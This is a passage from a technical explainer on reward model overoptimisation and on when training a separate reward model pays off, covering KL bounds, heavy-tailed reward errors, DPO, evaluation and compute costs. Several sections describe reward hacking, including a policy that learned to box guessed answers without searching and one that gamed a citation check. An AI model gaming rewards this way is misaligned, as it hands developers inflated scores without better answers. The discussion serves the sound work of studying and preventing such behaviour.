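Some of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting answers by a noisy score. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average then has a gold score only 1 point above average, on average, because noise accounts for half of the lead. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still improve the gold score, only more slowly. The fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed therefore needs another explanation,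 such as errors that become worse on unusual answers.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The number of samples determines how far best-of-n can move the distribution of answers. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

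KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats for n = 16, about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

The formula is exact if ties never occur and an upper bound if they do. For example, if the reference policy always gives the same answer, best-of-16 leaves it unchanged and the divergence is zero. The bound holds in general because we can attach a random number to each sample and use it to break ties. The formula is then exact for the answer and its number together, and ignoring the number can only reduce the divergence.

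Best-of-16 also can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before, because an answer can win only if it is among the 16 samples. A policy trained with reinforcement learning to the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats can make a few answers thousands of times more likely, as long as the average log-ratio stays low.

A change in style that neither the proxy nor the gold reward model detects can add many nats of KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. This is one reason not to compare different methods by their KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to start lowering it. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak.

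### What the penalty changes

The KL penalty in PPO is supposed to stop the policy before the gold score falls. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but no better gold score. They compare the effect to early stopping, since the policy follows the same gold curve but stops earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also made the divergence grow more slowly, even without an explicit penalty.

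If the KL penalty works like early stopping, the developer has to know where to stop. They can't determine this from the reward model's score, because it keeps rising after the actual quality of the outputs has peaked.

More recent experiments with PPO show the same pattern. Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps against a 44-million-parameter reward model, with a 7-billion-parameter model providing the gold scores. They compared several KL penalties, ensembles of three reward models and their own method, which uses a small extra network to correct each score. Their method delayed the fall in gold score and reached higher peaks, but the policy eventually overoptimised under every method. With a KL weight of 0.1, the differences between methods were smaller.

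### How much divergence the comparisons can support

How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much its reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If there are M comparisons and the policy's divergence is at most K nats, the average gain in quality is at most

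s·√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit on K reflects how selective the policy can be, because K nats is roughly enough to pick one answer out of e^K. The limit on M reflects how much the policy can learn from the labels, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and only a share p of those suit the prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the policy can still become more selective, but the labels can't help it choose better answers.

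With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this point comes at 5.3 nats. Doubling the comparisons moves it to 6.0 nats but raises the maximum gain by only 6%. In general, each doubling justifies about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach for any n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same answers by an exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the best policy for the KL-penalised objective.

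The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained between 95% and 99% of its variation. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula. The result held when noise reversed a third of the gold model's labels.

The theory treats each answer as unrelated to the others, whereas a real reward model can generalise from each comparison to other answers. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that the reference policy had already generated. A policy trained with PPO can produce answers that would never appear in 8,192 samples from the reference policy, and the reward model may score those answers least accurately.

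### When a small divergence hides a large error

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can keep it low while occasionally giving an answer that the reward model overrates enormously. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can make the KL penalty useless. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and the outcome depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

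In the first two rows of this table, the probability of an error of size t is about 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. In the last row it is e^(−t), which is light-tailed. In every row, the trained policy gives the overrated answer just often enough to raise the average score by 10 points, none of which reflects better quality.

| Size of the error | Reference probability | Trained probability | KL divergence |
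|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats |
| 1,000 | e^(−1000) | 1% | 9.9 nats |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, larger errors allow the policy to gain the same score with less KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty in the first row is only 0.008 points. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and true quality is no better than at the start.

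They proved a much more favourable result for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, which the policy can easily control. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that real errors break at least one of these conditions.

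The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama 7B chat model were approximately normal. The highest-scoring token sequence they found in a separate search scored 1.9 points above the chat model's average. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 but add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because the chat model was so unlikely to produce it.

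The test examined scores rather than errors, and covered only two reward models of at most 7 billion parameters. Even with heavy-tailed errors, reinforcement learning might not find the harmful policies, since they are only one family of high-scoring policies. Developers can also remove extreme errors by capping the score. With a cap of 5 points, an answer given 1% of the time can contribute at most 0.05 points to the average.

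Another option is to change the penalty, as Huang and colleagues did in 2024 when they proposed *chi-squared regularisation* for preference training. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so very large ratios count for much more. In both heavy-tailed rows of the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, so it doesn't shrink as the error grows. The policy can't raise its average score by more than the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the scores under the reference policy. This bound protects against any errors that leave that variance finite.

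However, a chi-squared penalty also discourages good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 10,000 to 90% produces a KL divergence of about 8 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 8,100. A developer would have to decide whether a rare answer with a high score is more likely to be a discovery or a mistake.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

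Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the dataset's in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how the resulting win rates changed with KL divergence, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve.

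This is less surprising if we treat DPO's implicit reward as the proxy, because it too can be wrong about answers the preference comparisons don't cover.

Correcting for length changed the relationship between divergence and win rate, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length. So a model can still learn the wrong thing under a tight limit on divergence, because a superficial habit may be the easiest change to make within that limit.

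### What an independent final evaluation needs

Researchers could find where the gold score peaked in the gold-model experiments because they could measure it. Developers who want to please real users have no such score, so they need evidence that was not used in training.

The evaluation should use new answers from the finished policy to prompts kept out of training. Judges can measure whether training helped by comparing these with the reference policy's answers to the same prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which.

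The judges should also be unlikely to share the reward model's mistakes. If both tend to rate longer answers higher, for example, their agreement is weak evidence of quality. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is a poor choice, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that even the members of an ensemble learn similar misleading cues. People can judge open-ended answers, and automatic tests can check code or mathematics. A prompted language model is cheaper, but developers should first check its judgements against people's on a sample of the finished policy's answers.

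Detecting small improvements takes large samples. A win rate from 600 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 points, and halving that takes about 2,500 comparisons in total. Developers also need separate prompts for choosing a checkpoint and for reporting its result. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and their measured win rates have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points. The checkpoint with the highest win rate will, on average, appear almost 4 points better than it is, by chance alone. Choosing a checkpoint by a noisy win rate inflates that win rate, just as choosing answers by a noisy proxy score inflates the proxy score.

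The reward model's score is still useful alongside these results. If it keeps rising across checkpoints while the independent win rate levels off or falls, the policy has probably passed the peak. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, or collect comparisons of the answers that the reward model and the judges rank differently.

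## What a separate reward model costs and when it pays

PPO needs more memory and GPU time than DPO, mostly because of online reinforcement learning rather than the reward model. With networks of 8 billion parameters, the reward model accounts for a ninth of the extra memory. Training it can take less than a tenth of the GPU time that PPO then needs. A better reward model may not lead to a better policy, because that depends on how well the reward model suits the policy.

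### Memory

Training a network with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages. A frozen network needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each. A network of 8 billion parameters takes 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen. These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that the hardware stores while it processes text.

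| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 128 + 16 = 144 GB |
| Online training without a value network | Policy | Reference, reward model | 128 + 32 = 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 256 + 32 = 288 GB |

PPO needs 144 GB more memory than DPO, 128 GB for the value network and 16 GB for the reward model. A smaller reward model takes even less. At these rates, the 175-billion-parameter policy of Ouyang and colleagues would take 2,800 GB and their 6-billion-parameter reward model 12 GB. Training the reward model takes as much memory as training any other network of its size, but it ends before PPO begins, so it doesn't raise peak memory use.

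DPO can also run in 128 GB instead of 144 GB. Because the pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference policy's probabilities once, store them and unload the reference policy.

Many developers now avoid the value network by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and their average score replaces the baseline that the value network would have estimated. This saves memory but requires more generation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter GLM base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In two of its reinforcement learning stages, the policy generated 4,096 answers per step, 16 for each of 256 prompts. In a coding stage, it initially generated 8,192 per step, 64 for each of 128 prompts.

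### GPU time

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a reward model at the 8-billion-parameter scale took 64 GPU-hours for each pass over the data. A PPO run at the same scale took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, which is 12 times as much.

A developer who has to search for good settings needs more compute than a single training run uses. Malik and colleagues considered three learning rates and one, two or three passes over the data. Running all nine combinations separately would take 18 passes, or 1,152 GPU-hours, which is more than the PPO run. A developer who reuses known settings avoids most of this compute.

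Reinforcement learning takes so long partly because the policy generates its answers one token at a time. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute used to train a model of the same name, which Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work from an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The two DPO stages took about 1,000 GPU-hours and the two reinforcement learning stages about 50,500. The stages trained on different tasks, so these figures don't show how much compute each method would need to reach the same result. The developers estimate that the GPUs ran at about 66% of their peak speed during DPO and 35% during the first stage of reinforcement learning. They attribute the lower figure to short, varied tasks and to computing rewards alongside training.

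Scoring the answers took a modest share of the compute. Thomson's rewards came partly from language-model judges, which occupied 32 GPUs throughout reinforcement learning and used about 6,400 GPU-hours, or 13% of the compute for these stages. For a smaller version with 35 billion parameters, the developers reserved the same 32 GPUs for the judges, and the share rose to 22%.

### When training a reward model is cheaper than prompting a judge

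A prompted judge needs no training run, but it usually takes more compute per score than a reward model. A rough count of arithmetic operations shows when the reward model uses less compute overall. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6.

Suppose a prompt and its answer total 500 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needs 8 trillion operations to score the answer. A 32-billion-parameter judge that also reads 300 tokens of instructions and writes a 200-token assessment needs 64 trillion, so using the reward model saves 56 trillion operations per score.

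Malik and colleagues trained some of their reward models on about 270,000 pairs. One pass over that many pairs, at 500 tokens per answer, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The savings would offset this after about 230,000 scored answers, or 57 steps of reinforcement learning at 4,096 answers per step. If the judge first has to grade every answer in the training pairs, offsetting the total would take about 850,000 answers, or just over 200 steps.

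A developer who wants to label one batch of 160,000 answers for DPO would therefore save computation by using the judge directly, unless a reward model already exists. This calculation assumes that the judge and the reward model score answers equally well. If the judge is more accurate, it may be worth using even when it requires more computation.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

Some developers retrain the reward model as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on, as Llama 3's developers did in each round. Another pass takes only 64 GPU-hours, but retraining is of little use without comparisons of the new policy's answers. Labelling 10,000 pairs at one minute each would take people 167 hours per round.

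Human labelling is therefore the main recurring cost. Using an open reward model or a prompted judge avoids this cost, but either may score the new answers inaccurately.

### How much a better reward model improves PPO

Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the data, the algorithm and the reward model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Better preference data made the largest difference, with gains of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. Using PPO instead of DPO added up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Larger reward models improved mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere. These are the largest gains, so a typical project should expect less. A developer with limited money should probably improve the preference data first.

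Malik and colleagues later tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously released. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The six categories include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

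PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, and each policy's results were averaged over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models, scored 60.3. The reward models were also used for best-of-16 sampling on a different set of tasks, so the last two columns of this table are not directly comparable.

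| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy's base model and prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two trained only on prompts from another dataset | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

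Among the nine matched reward models, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy trained with PPO. The most accurate reward model produced a policy that scored 59.8, while the least accurate produced one that scored 60.2. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model with a benchmark score of only 55.5. The nine policies averaged 60.1, slightly below the DPO model, even though the PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate them. In this setting, a reward model and PPO therefore required far more resources than DPO and brought at most a very small gain.

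PPO does need a reasonably accurate reward model, as the second row shows. Training against the worst of the three models with reversed labels left the policy well below its starting point. But none of the matched models scored between 41.4 and 49.8, so the experiment doesn't show where extra accuracy stops helping.

### When the reward model does not match the policy

The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them improved policies by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. This is surprising because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same Llama base model and use the same tokens. The two reward models trained on different prompts also did worse than the matched ones, but by less.

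Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch matters, but they found that reward models tend to rank their own base model's answers higher than other reward models do. That could push a policy towards answers typical of another model. A plausible reason for the different best-of-16 result is that best-of-16, unlike PPO, can't move the policy towards unusual answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

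The scale of the scores could also explain the gap, because stretching the scores has the same effect as lowering β. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with β reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. The lower β is equivalent to stretching the scores by 54%, so this test doesn't rule out a larger difference in scale.

RewardBench 2 recommends applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the model with the highest benchmark score. If the preference data are available, anyone who can run PPO can afford the 64 GPU-hours per pass. Downloading is safer for best-of-n, where RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models.

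### An open reward model as the last stage

Rufus-Air shows that a reward model can help even when it doesn't share the policy's base model. Chang and colleagues trained a GLM policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model based on Qwen. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while scores on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. They had no GLM-based reward model to compare with the Qwen-based one, so a matched model might have done better still. The official GLM-4.5-Air still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

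This was the last of eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning came first, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The developers generally used reliable rewards in the early stages and exploitable ones in the late stages. Introducing exploitable rewards late leaves less time for *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without giving better answers. This order doesn't protect what the policy learned earlier, because every stage updates the same parameters.

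They chose online training over DPO so that the reward model would score the policy's own answers. Choosing the prompts proved difficult:

- Unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset made the policy worse at coding and following instructions. The final run used 75,815 prompts that remained after the developers removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers.
- On HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model had separated this dataset's chosen and rejected answers more widely than those of the other two datasets, so a wide gap on existing pairs did not predict useful training.
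- The reward model could not reliably judge complex instructions or tasks involving tools, so they left those prompts out.

They also penalised long answers, because earlier stages had made answers longer without making them more useful.

Using an open model mainly spared the developers from collecting human labels. They wanted a recipe that others could reproduce without collecting new human judgements. The saving in compute was small. The supervised stage alone took about 13 days on 512 GPUs, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, and even a nine-run search for reward model settings at Malik and colleagues' rates would have added less than 1% to that.

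### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

Thomson's developers used DPO before reinforcement learning because it could teach habits such as the right output format with fewer resources. Supervised fine-tuning could have taught the same habits, but in their experiments it quickly weakened the model's general abilities, while DPO weakened them much less.

The first DPO stage covered a broad mixture of tasks, and the second used single decisions from long research tasks. For example, the developers used a simple rule to rank answers that called a search tool above answers that gave facts without searching. For summaries and reports, a judge scored how well the sources supported each claim, and the developers discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10. Because they labelled the pairs once, before training, they could use a stronger judge than they could have run during reinforcement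 learning.

Reinforcement learning needs some better answers to reinforce, so a policy that always gives the same fairly good answer would be a poor starting point. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled several answers to each held-out prompt and recorded the highest reward. The DPO policy did better than its starting model at every sample size they tested, and its best reward kept rising as they drew more answers, so it had become more reliable while still producing varied answers. This is indirect evidence that DPO helps, because they measured the policy before reinforcement learning.

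Apertus 1.5's developers reversed this order, so the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning is often a question of which to run first.

### Programmatic checks and rubrics instead of a learned score

Rufus-Air uses a learned scalar reward only in its last stage. Programs check the answers for mathematics and code. Tests and fixed rules provide the reward for most tasks involving tools, and a language-model judge compares the results of web searches with known answers. Thomson's reinforcement learning rewards are all programmatic checks or judge scores. Thomson also uses neither a value network nor a KL penalty against a frozen reference. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, that setup would take 128 GB, plus the memory the judges need.

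A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. Thomson's rubrics for legal reasoning and drafting have four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7. The reward uses the geometric mean of these scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 average 5.5, but their geometric mean is 4.3. An answer that isn't the kind of document the user asked for gets zero, however well written it is.

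Rubrics still require human work, but experts write criteria instead of comparing answers. Comparisons become outdated as the policy changes, whereas a criterion such as "supports each claim with a source" can apply to any later policy. A learned reward model remains useful where people can recognise a better answer but can't easily say what makes it better.

Judges also introduce a kind of noise that an ordinary reward model largely avoids, because they may give the same answer a different score each time. Chen and colleagues measured this by scoring each answer repeatedly:

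(signal/noise)² = (variance between answers scored once)/(variance when rescoring the same answer) − 1

If the two variances are 0.05 and 0.02, the ratio is 1.5, so real differences between answers account for more of the variation than noise does. A ratio of zero means that all the apparent differences are noise. A judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing can still have a high ratio, so Chen and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with experts' preferences.

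GRPO can amplify this noise because it normally divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 answers get the same score and one scores higher. After the division, the higher-scoring answer's advantage is 3.75 whether its lead is 1.0 or 0.1. When Chang and colleagues left out the division in their web search stage, the policy did better on held-out questions at every matching checkpoint.

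A policy can also exploit programmatic checks. Chang and colleagues at first gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box, and the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. The shortcut in Thomson's smaller version was less harmful. The share of claims without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%, which was easy to achieve because any citation counted. The share of claims that their cited sources supported rose more slowly, from 47% to 65%.

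### Choosing for a particular project

A developer should first ask whether a program can reliably check the answers. If it can, the developer doesn't need a learned score, however much data or compute is available. For subjective tasks, the choice depends mostly on how many new answers need scores. Before a developer uses an open reward model, it should pass a test on a few hundred labelled pairs of the policy's own answers. A short training run is also worthwhile if the developer plans to use PPO, because reward models that ranked answers well did not always produce good policies in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

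| Circumstances | A separate reward model is worthwhile if | Another method is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The policy will keep producing new answers that need labels | The pairs are fixed and already labelled, so DPO can use them directly |
| Type of task | People can recognise better answers but can't easily write down the criteria | Programs can check the answers, or experts can write a clear rubric for a judge |
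| Reuse | Several training rounds, related policies or best-of-n will use the same scores | Only one small batch needs labels, so a prompted judge is cheaper |
| Compute | There is enough for repeated generation, or for one large batch of new answers followed by DPO | There is only enough to train the policy on existing pairs with DPO |
| Open reward models | One ranks the policy's own answers well and works in a short trial, or the developer has comparisons to train a matching one | None is suitable and there are no comparisons, so a judge or a rubric is the practical choice |
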